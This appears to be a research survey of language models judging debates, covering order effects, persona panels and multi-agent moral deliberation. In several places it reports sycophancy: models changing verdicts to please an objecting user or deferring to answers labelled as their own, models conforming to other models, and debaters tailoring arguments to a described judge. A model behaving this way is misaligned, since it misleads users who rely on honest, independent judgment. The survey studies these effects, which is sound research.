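| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate, most uneven pair | Verdict changed when order reversed | Changed by one-sided argument, earlier verdict hidden | Changed by one-sided argument, earlier verdict shown |
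|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

For Gemini, the last three columns come from version 3.1, because Google had withdrawn version 3.

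A judge can have a low persuadability score because it has a considered view or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. The second explanation probably fits GPT-5 nano. The stronger advocate gained little with it, yet reversing the order changed more than half its verdicts, and a single argument usually persuaded it. Gemini looks more like a judge with its own view, since its position changed least in all three of the other tests.

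Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict five times as often when the prompt showed that it had already ruled the other way. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, because in that prompt a user appeared to object to the model's answer. A case with two opposing advocates has no single user to please.

Some of the persuasion came from the substance of the legal arguments. The researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a second copy of itself that had also seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, though usually by a small margin, taking 51% to 68% of trials.

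It is less clear whether the judges' favourite advocates were the best. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100 (kappa 0.12). Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the model judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive.

### How law differs from open moral questions

In a legal debate, both sides accept that statutes, precedents and the purpose of a rule matter, even if they disagree about what follows from them. In a debate on assisted dying, the speakers may disagree about whether religious duty or personal choice should count at all. The models judging legal debates also had to decide as a court in that country would, which they could do without deciding whether the law was just, whereas judging a moral question requires deciding what is right.

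The selection of questions differs even more. Suttle and Lillis looked for cases on which experts had disagreed, while the 145 moral and opinion questions were selected because every debater gave stable answers to them. This difference alone could make verdicts depend more on the advocate in the legal cases. If ties were as common between o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as between the average pair, o3 won at most about 56% of all verdicts in their moral debates. The best legal advocates won a far larger share against the weakest.

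The comparison isn't exact, because the judges and advocates differed and the legal advocates couldn't answer each other. Still, the stable verdicts on the 145 questions are poor evidence that arguments would have little effect on a divisive question. A better test would use moral questions on which both people and models are split.

### Hanson's policy debates

In *LLM-judged policy debates*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes using a model's ability to change its answer. He argues that conventional wisdom on many policies conflicts with details that experts know, but that experts who point this out are accused of political bias. Language models have usually learned both the conventional wisdom and the details, but when asked about a policy, they repeat the conventional wisdom because they don't detect the conflict unless someone points it out.

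In his procedure, two people agree to debate a policy claim and choose a model to judge it. All three write an initial position of up to about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words, citing expert sources, by a deadline such as the next day. The model analyses both submissions and states its new position. The debaters reply, the model updates again, and after a third round it gives its final verdict.

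Hanson thinks three rounds should be enough to force the model to recognize where its first answer conflicts with expert knowledge. Its verdict should then depend more on how that knowledge bears on the claim. He also suggests training the model beforehand on a framework both debaters accept, such as economic efficiency, so they needn't argue about which standard to use.

The procedure improves on the test with Claude 3.5 Haiku because the judge gives its position before reading any arguments. Both debaters also write to the same deadline, so neither gets an extra reply. The legal results are still a reason to run each debate twice, changing the order in which the model reads the submissions.

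The experiments give mixed support for the idea that a model will change its answer when it sees neglected evidence. The legal advocates who knew the original arguments did better, as Hanson would expect, but the gain was usually small. In the factual debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time beforehand when it had no assigned belief, so it had a good chance to correct itself. Yet when told to hold a false belief, it became slightly less accurate after hearing both sides. Hanson's judge would start from its own default answer rather than an assigned one, so it might be easier to persuade.

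The model might change its position because one debater was better, not because the debate exposed a real conflict in its views. Debaters could check this by swapping sides and repeating the debate before a fresh copy of the model. If the score moves from 40 to 70 when the stronger debater supports the claim, and from 40 to 20 when they oppose it, the verdict depends more on the debater than on the evidence.

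The judge's earlier positions could also affect its later ones. When the models could see their own earlier statements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict much more often and GPT-5.1 slightly less often. A fresh copy of the judge could give a verdict after reading only the debaters' submissions, to show how much the judge's earlier statements matter.

Hanson's claim that people are less likely to accuse models of political bias is doubtful. One commenter on the post objected that all sides already accuse models of bias, and Hall's research found that users saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. An agreed framework might make the verdict easier to accept, but it would also narrow the question. If the framework were economic efficiency, the judge could decide whether the car ban's benefits exceed its costs. Someone who opposes the ban because it restricts freedom could accept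 that verdict and still oppose the ban.

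## Judges told to adopt a moral or political viewpoint

Hanson suggests handling clashing values by agreeing on one framework before the debate starts. Another approach is to use several judges with different viewpoints and compare their verdicts. When assessing the car ban, one judge could give priority to economic efficiency and another to personal freedom. Researchers usually create such judges by giving a model a persona, a description of a person's background or views to adopt.

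Assigning judges a viewpoint makes most sense when they have to decide which side is right. When they have to decide who argued better, a panel of judges with different viewpoints can still serve as a check, because a speech that wins even with judges who reject its conclusion probably won on the quality of its argument.

### Building a panel

The simplest persona is a label, such as "American conservative Republican". A demographic profile lists attributes such as age, sex and education, and a biography adds a story about the person's life. A persona can also include a real person's answers to earlier questions. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) cites evidence that people's past ratings or stated values predict their new ratings better than demographics do. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), which evaluates user interfaces, bases each persona on documented evidence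 and lets the personas influence one another's ratings.

The usual way to combine verdicts is a majority vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence and a 2–1 split as medium-confidence. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) offers weighted averages, and also averages that drop the most extreme scores (trimmed means). It flags outliers as possible "rogue judges".

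These methods suit judges all looking for the same right answer, but they can defeat the purpose of a panel meant to represent different viewpoints. If five personas score the speech for the car ban 8, 8, 7, 7 and 2, the mean is 6.4. Dropping the highest and lowest scores raises it to 7.3, but the 2 may have come from the only persona who depends on a car.

### Copies of real judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared AI judges given personas with the people they were meant to mirror. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical views, to judge debates between two copies of GPT-4o about whether a claim was true. The researchers then gave GPT-4o personas matching the participants' age, gender, education, type of area, politics and beliefs about the virus, vaccines and masks.

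| Judge | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o with personas the debaters couldn't see | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with personas the debaters could see | 78.5% |

Rahman and colleagues see the persona judges' higher accuracy as a reason to use them for oversight. But persona judges that are right more often than the people they imitate are not imitating them faithfully. After debates, the persona judges gave the same verdict as their human counterparts 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did without a persona (67.9%). For the sceptics, agreement fell from 70.4% without a persona to 64.8% with one.

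Even these figures make the personas look better than they are, because more accurate judges agree with people more often even if their mistakes are unrelated. If their mistakes were unrelated, the persona judges would still agree with people in about 0.77 × 0.70 + 0.23 × 0.30 = 61% of cases, only about 5 points below their actual rate. GPT-4o without a persona would agree in 58%, about 10 points below its actual rate.

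Personas did help when the judge heard from only one adviser, raising agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. A person's prior beliefs may matter more when nobody argues the other side.

All of these claims had factual answers, so a persona could help by making the judge more accurate. On the car ban, a persona would help by making the judge match the people the persona represents more closely, but it didn't do so in these debates.

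### Which traits change a moral verdict

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested personas on questions with no agreed answer. It used 131 AITA posts on which equal numbers of people had blamed the poster and the other party. Each of the 500 personas combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B rated who was to blame from 1 (strongly the poster) to 5 (strongly the others), so a rating of 3 matches the even human split.

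Without a persona, the average rating was 2.61 for Llama, 2.63 for Claude, 2.86 for GPT-4o and 3.15 for Qwen3. Ideology and personality changed the ratings most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas most. Personas high in openness or agreeableness were more lenient, and highly conscientious ones were harsher. Older personas were slightly harsher than younger ones. Among the three models that leaned towards blaming the author, gender and country had significant effects only on GPT-4o, and social class had no significant effect on any of them.

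Personas had a small effect on GPT-4o's average rating. The average was 2.72 with a sample of 100 personas, 0.14 lower than with none, and reversing the order of the two options lowered it by another 0.13. The same reversal raised Llama's average from 2.71 to 3.05, across the midpoint of the scale. Asking GPT-4o to imagine being a party to the quarrel had a much larger effect. It averaged 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the narrator's opponent. When a panel of personas judges a personal dispute, the prompts should therefore make clear that every persona is an outsider.

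The wording of the personas may explain some of the personality results. In the high-openness description, the model's "views are liberal", while in the low-openness one it tends to be conservative. Personality and ideology therefore overlap, so the instructions for an open-minded authoritarian-right persona conflict. The low-agreeableness description includes "immorality" and "selfishness", which few disagreeable people would accept as descriptions of themselves.

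For each post, the researchers then had ten pairs of disagreeing personas debate for up to five rounds. Each persona gave a new rating after its turn, and the debate ended if the two ratings converged. Libertarian personas reached agreement most often, while authoritarian ones did so less often and took longer.

A persona can reach agreement by persuading the other side or by giving way. Personas low in openness or agreeableness reached agreement less often, but when they did, the agreed rating tended to be their own original one. Libertarian-left personas did well at both reaching agreement and persuading the other side.

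Debating also made the models more certain, whether or not they had changed their rating. The average log probability of the chosen rating started between −0.30 and −0.22, depending on the persona's ideology, and rose to −0.01 for every ideology. In probability terms, that is a rise from roughly 74–80% to 99%. Weighting a panel's votes by confidence after such a debate would therefore make almost no difference.

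Liu, Song and colleagues had no demographic data on the posts' original voters, so they could compare the personas' verdicts only with general findings from psychology. The personas often shifted verdicts in the direction those findings suggest, but the researchers couldn't determine whether the shifts were the right size.

### What changes inside the model

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, examined whether a persona changes how a model represents a contested claim or only the answer it gives. They gave eight open models one-line instructions to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican.

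They first placed 9,493 common words on two scales in the models' internal activity, one running from liberal to conservative and the other from good to bad. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model, the two scales had almost no correlation without a persona (0.02). Words nearer "liberal" tended to be nearer "good" under the liberal persona (correlation 0.75), as did words nearer "conservative" under the conservative persona (0.79).

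They then trained probes to recognise true statements and acceptable actions, using only uncontroversial examples and no persona. The probes stayed accurate on ordinary examples under both personas, although one truth probe's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. For contested actions that conservatives would be expected to accept, the probes' outputs depended heavily on the persona. Depending on the probe, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

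The probes read the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything, so the persona changes more than the wording of the reply. However, the model may already be preparing its answer at that point. When Kozlowski and colleagues instead averaged activity over the whole user prompt, the two personas' scales differed in the same pattern but only about half as much.

The model also seems to use the rearranged scales. When the researchers pushed its activity along one scale, its ratings on the others changed too. Under the conservative persona, these side effects correlated at 0.74 with that persona's arrangement of the scales and at 0.57 with the liberal persona's. This is good evidence that personas affect the model's internal processing as well as its final answer. It doesn't show that the model's beliefs changed, because a probe may not distinguish claims the model treats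 as true from claims its persona would call true.

Llama kept some of its default views when told to adopt a different viewpoint. It rarely denied climate change, even when told to be conservative. This could make a persona less representative, but it could also keep a judge from endorsing false claims. The contested statements included the claim that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 US election, which a panel of judges with different viewpoints shouldn't settle by vote.

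The differences between the two personas resembled those between liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with an average correlation of 0.64. This is evidence that the personas capture something political, but people who write campaign emails may be more partisan than the voters a panel is supposed to represent.

### Caricature and lost variety

*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) distinguishes two errors in simulated groups. Caricature exaggerates stereotypical differences between groups, while flattening removes variety. Both appear when researchers compare personas with real members of the groups.

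Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 open models rate how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were on a five-point scale. They compared the probabilities that each model gave the five ratings with the ratings given by real people. Their similarity score adds up the gaps between the two cumulative distributions:

similarity = 1 − (sum of the gaps) / 4

In one example, four women rated a comment about men making laws on women's bodies. Two called it not offensive at all, one chose the middle rating and one called it very offensive. Their cumulative shares over the first four ratings were 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75. Llama 70B, told to answer as a woman, gave cumulative probabilities of 0.84, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00. The gaps between the two sets add up to 1.30, for a similarity of about 0.67. Without a persona, the similarity was 0.64. The persona brought the model slightly closer to the women,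 but the model put 84% of the probability on "not offensive at all" and so did not reflect their disagreement.

Across the study, judges without a persona were closest to White and college-educated raters. Adding personas made little difference on average to the models trained to follow instructions, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. On offensiveness, the Black persona lowered similarity to Black raters by 0.074, which is equivalent to moving about 30% of the model's probability one step further from their ratings.

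The table compares each group's real difference from the average rater with the shift its persona caused, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group and task | Real difference | Shift caused by persona |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The first persona exaggerated a real difference by about half, the second introduced a difference that barely existed, and the third shifted ratings in the wrong direction. Personas also improved some scores by accident. The models had rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58), so almost any increase in the ratings improved the match, even if it had nothing to do with the group named.

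In the models' base versions, personas improved similarity for every racial, gender and education group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that instruction training may be a source of the problem. The models rated texts rather than judging arguments, but a judge that overestimates how much a group takes offence could also misjudge how that group would receive a heated speech.

Newer models have similar problems with policy questions. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave 640 Korean personas to GPT-6 Sol and compared the model's choices on eight policies with national surveys. With no persona, the share choosing each option differed from the survey result by 41 percentage points on average. Adding four demographic attributes reduced the error to 30 points, but with a full biography it was 31. Five other models, including Claude Haiku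 5.5, did about as badly.

The personas were also too alike. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave an identical pair of answers 4% to 8% of the time, while two matching personas did so 46% to 47% of the time. Adding more personas of this kind to a panel would not make it much more varied. The personas also did not reliably reproduce differences between groups. When the survey showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) likewise found that personas for groups that respond very differently often produced similar outputs.

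Using real people's records helped only partly. Jang and colleagues built 498 personas from participants' records in a 2017 Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants who took a side, 57% wanted to resume. Across the six models, the corresponding share ranged from 29% to 89%. The models usually identified which of two groups was more supportive when the real gap exceeded five points, but they were off by 10 to 32 points on each group's support.

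### Drift during a long exchange

A model can also gradually lose its assigned persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence of significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the original instruction has less influence as the text grows. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that cold personas became warmer and sarcastic ones less hostile, moving towards each model's usual tone.

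Personas' opinions can also drift during a discussion. Jang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which simulated partisans moved towards the underlying model's stance. In Jang and colleagues' own policy discussions, 35% to 50% of personas changed sides within three rounds. On six of seven questions, groups ended up close together whether they began unanimously for the policy, unanimously against it or evenly split. They tended to settle on the side that most personas had favoured in the survey. On two climate questions, that side was the opposite of GPT-6 Sol's answer without a persona, so personas don't always drift towards the underlying model's view.

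Similar changes occurred when each persona saw only its own earlier turns, so persuasion by others can't explain most of them. Restating the persona's position in one line sharply reduced the changes. But a judge that keeps its verdict because the prompt repeats it isn't responding to the debate either. It would be better to remind the judge of its values than of its verdict, and to use a fresh copy of the model for each transcript.

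### Choosing and weighting the viewpoints

The best argument for a panel is that a single judge already has a viewpoint, but users can't see it from the verdict. If the efficiency judge backs the car ban and the freedom judge opposes it, users can at least see that the result depends on values, so even a 3–3 split could be useful.

Someone has to choose the viewpoints, and that choice can decide the outcome. A panel with one socialist, one liberal and one conservative covers only the left-right spectrum and leaves out religious and rural objections that don't fit on it. Demographic groups are a poor substitute for viewpoints because people within each group disagree. The organiser could let both debaters nominate viewpoints, but each would have a reason to nominate ones that favour their own side.

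Weighting the viewpoints raises a similar problem. Suppose 55% of residents hold a viewpoint whose persona supports the car ban, while 30% and 15% hold two viewpoints whose personas oppose it. The ban loses 2–1 if each viewpoint gets one vote, but wins 55–45 if votes are weighted by population. Equal votes give small groups more influence per person. Weighted votes turn the panel into a simulated opinion poll, and current personas are bad at simulating polls. Reporting each viewpoint's verdict separately avoids having to choose weights, but doesn't produce a winner.

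Personas built on one model also share its errors, so if the model misses a rebuttal, every persona will probably miss it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that even nine different models provided only about as much information as two independent votes, and it warns that unanimous verdicts are less informative than they look. Debaters who know the panel can also exploit it, since models often pick a side to suit a judge described to them.

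A more careful panel would run each persona on several models. Four viewpoints on three models would give 12 verdicts. If the conservative persona reached the same verdict on all three models, the result would be less likely to depend on one model's quirks, though the models could still share a stereotype of conservatives. To check for that, researchers would need real conservatives to judge some of the same debates.

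## Several models settling a moral dilemma together

The judges on a panel usually work separately, and a program combines their verdicts. They can also confer, as a jury does. Each model gives a verdict with its reasons, reads what the others wrote, and then keeps or changes its verdict, so every model is both a judge and a debater. The discussion ends when all the models agree or after a fixed number of rounds.

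Suppose three models start out divided over the car ban and end up agreeing that the city should adopt it. The final verdict doesn't show whether one of them made a point that the others had missed or two of them copied the third.

### Parallel and turn-by-turn debates

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) ran more than 30,000 debates on the 1,000 AITA posts from early 2025 that Reddit's commenters disagreed on most. They also used AITA posts to test how rewording affects a single judge, and the main models in the debates, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose from the same five verdicts as in that test. The prompt described agreement as desirable but told the models to put the correct verdict first and not to switch just to reach consensus.

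In the parallel debate format, neither model sees the other's first verdict before giving its own. In the turn-by-turn format, the second model reads the first one's verdict and explanation before giving any verdict. Both formats allow up to four rounds.

In parallel debates, GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed immediately on 66.1% of posts, agreed after initially disagreeing on another 24.5%, and never agreed on 9.4%. Claude revised its first verdict on 28.2% of posts and GPT-4.1 on 3.1%. Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 revised only six of its 1,000 verdicts, or 0.6%. The two initially disagreed but later agreed on 290 posts, so on at least 284 of them only Gemini changed its verdict. When Claude debated Gemini, each revised about a third of its verdicts.

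The final verdicts were therefore similar to GPT-4.1's first ones. GPT-4.1 had blamed only the other party in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, while Claude and Gemini had done so in 51% to 56%. The verdicts of a panel run this way tend towards those of its least flexible member, whether or not that member has the best arguments.

GPT-4.1 behaved quite differently when the models took turns. It immediately agreed with Claude in nearly 90% of the debates where Claude spoke first. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, Claude immediately agreed in only about 40%, well below the 66.1% of posts on which the two agreed without seeing each other's verdicts. Reading GPT-4.1's case seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree. When Gemini spoke second, it immediately agreed with either model about 90% of the time.

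When all three models took turns, almost every debate ended in agreement, but the order affected what they agreed on. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, the group blamed only the other party in over 70% of debates. This effect disappeared when Claude went second.

Gemini's verdicts changed before it read anything from another model. It blamed only the other party in 26% to 27% of posts when judging alone, but in 51% to 52% in the first round of a parallel debate. The solo and debate prompts differed in several ways, so the prospect of a debate may not fully explain the change. GPT-4.1's and Claude's verdicts changed much less.

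### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen summarised these patterns with a statistical formula. It gives each possible verdict a score, which is its log-odds up to a constant shared by all the verdicts:

score = θ + φ + α × repeat + γ₁ × earlier + γ₂ × current

θ is the model's general tendency to give that verdict, and φ is how strongly the dilemma itself favors it. "Repeat" is 1 if the model gave that verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise. "Earlier" is the number of times the verdict came up in previous rounds, and "current" is the number of models that have already given it in this round, which is always zero in a parallel debate. The probability of a verdict is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all five verdicts' scores.

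The coefficient α measures inertia, a model's tendency to repeat its own earlier verdict. The two γ coefficients measure conformity, its tendency to adopt verdicts it has seen other models give. The table shows each coefficient as an odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of a verdict.

| Model | Own verdict last round | Each match in earlier rounds | Each match already given this round |
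|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

GPT-4.1 has the highest inertia and the highest conformity within a round. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose that GPT-4.1 would clear a narrator 80% of the time and blame them 20% of the time if it ignored the other verdicts. The odds of blame are then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

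In a turn-by-turn debate, the other model speaks first and blames the narrator. This multiplies GPT-4.1's odds of blaming the narrator by 9.20, from 0.25 to 2.3, which is a probability of 2.3/3.3, or about 70%.

In a parallel debate, GPT-4.1 has probably cleared the narrator before it reads the other model's verdict against the narrator. In the second round, GPT-4.1's own earlier verdict divides the odds that it blames the narrator by 8.31, while the other model's verdict multiplies them by only 1.30. The odds are then 0.25 × 1.30 / 8.31 = 0.039, a probability of about 4%.

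The inertia term may partly measure consistent judgment rather than reluctance to change an answer. The formula accounts for a model's general preferences and for features of the dilemma that affect every model, but not for a model's considered view of a particular dilemma. A model that judged the case afresh in every round would often reach the same verdict, and the formula could count that as inertia.

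Separate evidence suggests that models also defer to answers presented as their own. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had models rate moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed them a rating they hadn't chosen. When the prompt called this GPT-4o's own previous answer, GPT-4o favoured it over its real choice 91% of the time. The figure was 44% when the prompt attributed the rating to the user and 17% when it attributed it to another AI. Newer models did this less often, and GPT-5.4 adopted its supposed earlier answer 12% of the time.

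The conformity terms count verdicts, but each verdict came with up to two paragraphs of explanation, so we can't tell from GPT-4.1's ratio of 9.20 whether it was following Claude's vote or its argument. The exact size of the ratio is also uncertain, since it fell to about 6 when the researchers added a term for the individual debate, although GPT-4.1 remained the most conformist of the three models.

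Not all models conform in this way. In another set of debates, DeepSeek-V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT-4.1, but its odds of choosing a verdict roughly halved if another model had already given that verdict in the same round.

### Shared values and changed instructions

Models that agree on a verdict could still disagree about the reasons. To check, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy. They measured the overlap between two explanations by dividing the number of values they shared by the total number of distinct values in the two. If two explanations have five values each and share three, their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

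The overlap rose from 0.27 to 0.42 in debates where GPT-4.1 and Gemini first disagreed but later agreed, and only from 0.23 to 0.27 in debates where they never agreed. The other pairs showed the same pattern. An overlap of 0.42 is fairly high for such a subjective task, since a human and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 0.53 when labelling the same explanations.

GPT-4.1 appealed more than the others to personal autonomy and honest communication, and Claude and Gemini often took up its appeals to personal liberty after changing their verdicts. GPT-4.1 may have persuaded them about what mattered in the case, or they may have switched for other reasons and then defended their new verdicts with arguments they had just read.

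The researchers also told the models in the prompt that agreement mattered as much as the right answer. This made all three revise more often, but GPT-4.1 remained much less flexible than the others. According to the paper's text, agreement did not become more common, although its figures show that it did for two of the three pairs. The share of debates without agreement fell from 9.4% to 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and Claude and from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, but rose slightly for Claude and Gemini.

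When the models were told to focus on convincing their opponent, every pair failed to agree more often. A prompt that stressed empathy made them cite empathy 29% to 95% more often, but the debates went much as before. Prompts can therefore change what models talk about and how readily they give way, but these prompts didn't remove the differences between models.

### Reconsidering alone

In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, Claude revised 28.2% of its verdicts in debates with GPT-4.1. The study had no control in which Claude was asked to think again without a debate, so it might have revised some of them anyway.

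In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice knowledge questions. When the copies disagreed, each reconsidered its answer alone and, in a separate run, after seeing the others' answers. Reconsidering alone changed 37% of answers. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29.3% changed to another copy's answer in the run where the copies saw each other's answers. The share of answers changed by reconsidering alone ranges from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so each model needs its own control for this effect.

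In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 2,400 questions, divided equally between knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgement, and safety. Three copies of a small open model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B) answered each question, then read one another's responses and answered again over three rounds. In the control condition, called reflection, the copies reconsidered for the same number of rounds but saw only their own earlier responses.

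To find out when a model changes its mind, the researchers reconstructed the point after it had read the other responses but before it had written any reasoning, and forced an answer there. The table shows how often, in cases where the model went on to change its answer, the forced answer already matched the new one.

| Model | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
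| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Qwen's figure in debate was 75% to 78% on moral trade-offs and questions about ethical frameworks. Much of the reasoning that models write after reading each other's arguments therefore defends a choice they have already made, which makes transcripts a poor guide to what changed their answers. The models may still have taken the arguments into account, since a person can also be convinced by the time they finish reading a page and only then explain why.

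Debate also raised the share of unanimous groups by 37 percentage points on moral trade-offs and 34 points on public policy compared with reflection, again with Qwen. One trade-off was whether a school should group pupils by ability if this raises average results but widens the gap between the strongest and weakest. On questions with a clear moral answer, debate made almost no difference because the copies already agreed.

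Claude Opus 5 wrote these trade-offs and policy questions, and the researchers do not report checking whether people find them contested. The 220 trade-offs are also variants of only 51 scenarios.

### Three votes, one opinion

Agreement is strong evidence only if the judges reached it separately. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If they judge independently, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.3³ = 2.7%. A unanimous verdict is then right about 93% of the time (34.3/37.0). If two of the judges always copy the third, every verdict is unanimous but still right only 70% of the time.

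Batra and colleagues measured ρ, the correlation between the copies' errors, and converted it into a number of independent voters:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

The formula gives three effective voters when the correlation ρ is 0 and one when it is 1. A correlation of 0.9 gives 3/2.8, or about 1.07, which was the figure for all three models after three rounds of debate. After reflection, the figure was between 1.27 and 1.62, still below three because copies of the same model share many mistakes even when they don't communicate. On questions that had initially divided the copies, the figure was 1.02 to 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection.

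This result is partly due to agreement itself. Once all three copies give the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so even an excellent discussion that ended in unanimity would count as about one voter. A low figure therefore means that two more models agreeing after a debate adds little to the evidence from one, but it doesn't prove that the verdict is bad.

The discussions in this experiment did little to help the models find the right answer, though. Accuracy was about one percentage point higher than in a vote taken beforehand with Qwen and Gemma, and Llama showed no clear improvement. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after discussion than after reflection. Groups that started with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

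Calculating the number of effective voters requires knowing which answers are right, so nobody can do it for the car ban. The large rise in unanimity on moral and policy questions suggests that models lose much of their independence there too. Anyone using such a panel should therefore record the verdicts the models gave before reading one another's responses. If they backed the ban 2–1 at first and 3–0 after discussion, the 2–1 split better reflects how much separate judges agree.

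### Allies, majorities and group shifts

Newer models don't simply follow the majority. In another experiment by Wang and Koch, a model rated 78 moral dilemmas, read arguments from three copies of itself and then rated the dilemmas again. The researchers had assigned each copy a position for or against the original rating. The table shows how the probability of the original rating changed, in percentage points, for four of the seven models.

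| Model | All three support it | One supports, two oppose | All three oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +32 | +39 | +25 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | +17 | +31 | −13 |
| GPT-4o | +13 | +27 | −15 |
| Phi-4 | +25 | −9 | −36 |

Phi-4, a smaller model, became steadily less confident as opposition grew. The other three models were most confident when a majority disagreed with them and only one other model agreed. GPT-5.4 also kept its position against a majority, but its original rating fell by 38 points when all three copies disagreed with it.

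Wang and Koch compare this with classic experiments in which people resist a group much better if one other person dissents. But the ally also supplies an argument for the model's original rating. Without an ally, the model reads three arguments against that rating and none for it, so a judge who cared only about arguments might also give way.

Other studies find that groups of models agree too easily. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), models assigned a centrist position adopted stances during debates on five contentious topics. *DEBATE* (2025) recorded the opinions of 2,788 people before and after discussions in groups of four, and found that models playing the participants converged faster and more fully than the people had.

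Discussion can also move a whole group away from where its members started. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable it is to harm someone for the greater good. The models either answered alone or discussed each dilemma with one or two copies of themselves for six rounds before giving a private rating.

On dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, such as pushing a person to save five others, discussion multiplied the odds of a more accepting rating by about 1.8. A model that accepted the harm 30% of the time on its own would accept it about 44% of the time after a discussion. All six models shifted in this direction, although GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. Ratings did not shift significantly when the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch.

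Conformity alone doesn't easily explain this, because copies of one model start from about the same average view, and following one another should keep them near it. Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. The cause seems to vary between models. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when the benefit was large, while Llama 3.3 also became more accepting of some actions with worse outcomes.

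Keshmirian and colleagues didn't have a model reconsider alone for six rounds, so some of the shift could come from longer deliberation rather than from discussion with other models. Either way, testing each judge separately wouldn't show how they would rule as a group. A model that opposes pushing someone in front of a trolley when asked alone may become less opposed after discussing the case with copies of itself.

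### Conformity or a reasonable change of mind

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines conformity as giving the majority more weight than one's own evidence justifies. By that definition, a model that changes its verdict after reading other models' verdicts isn't necessarily conforming, because an unsure judge has good reason to consider other views. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models followed a majority more readily when they were less certain of their own answer.

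Several results suggest that models respond to more than the number of votes. Batra and colleagues showed a model either only the answers of other copies of itself or only their reasoning. On values questions, the reasoning accounted for 66% to 70% of the combined influence. Models were also influenced more by being told that another model had a good track record than by being told it was a professor, as a sensible judge would be.

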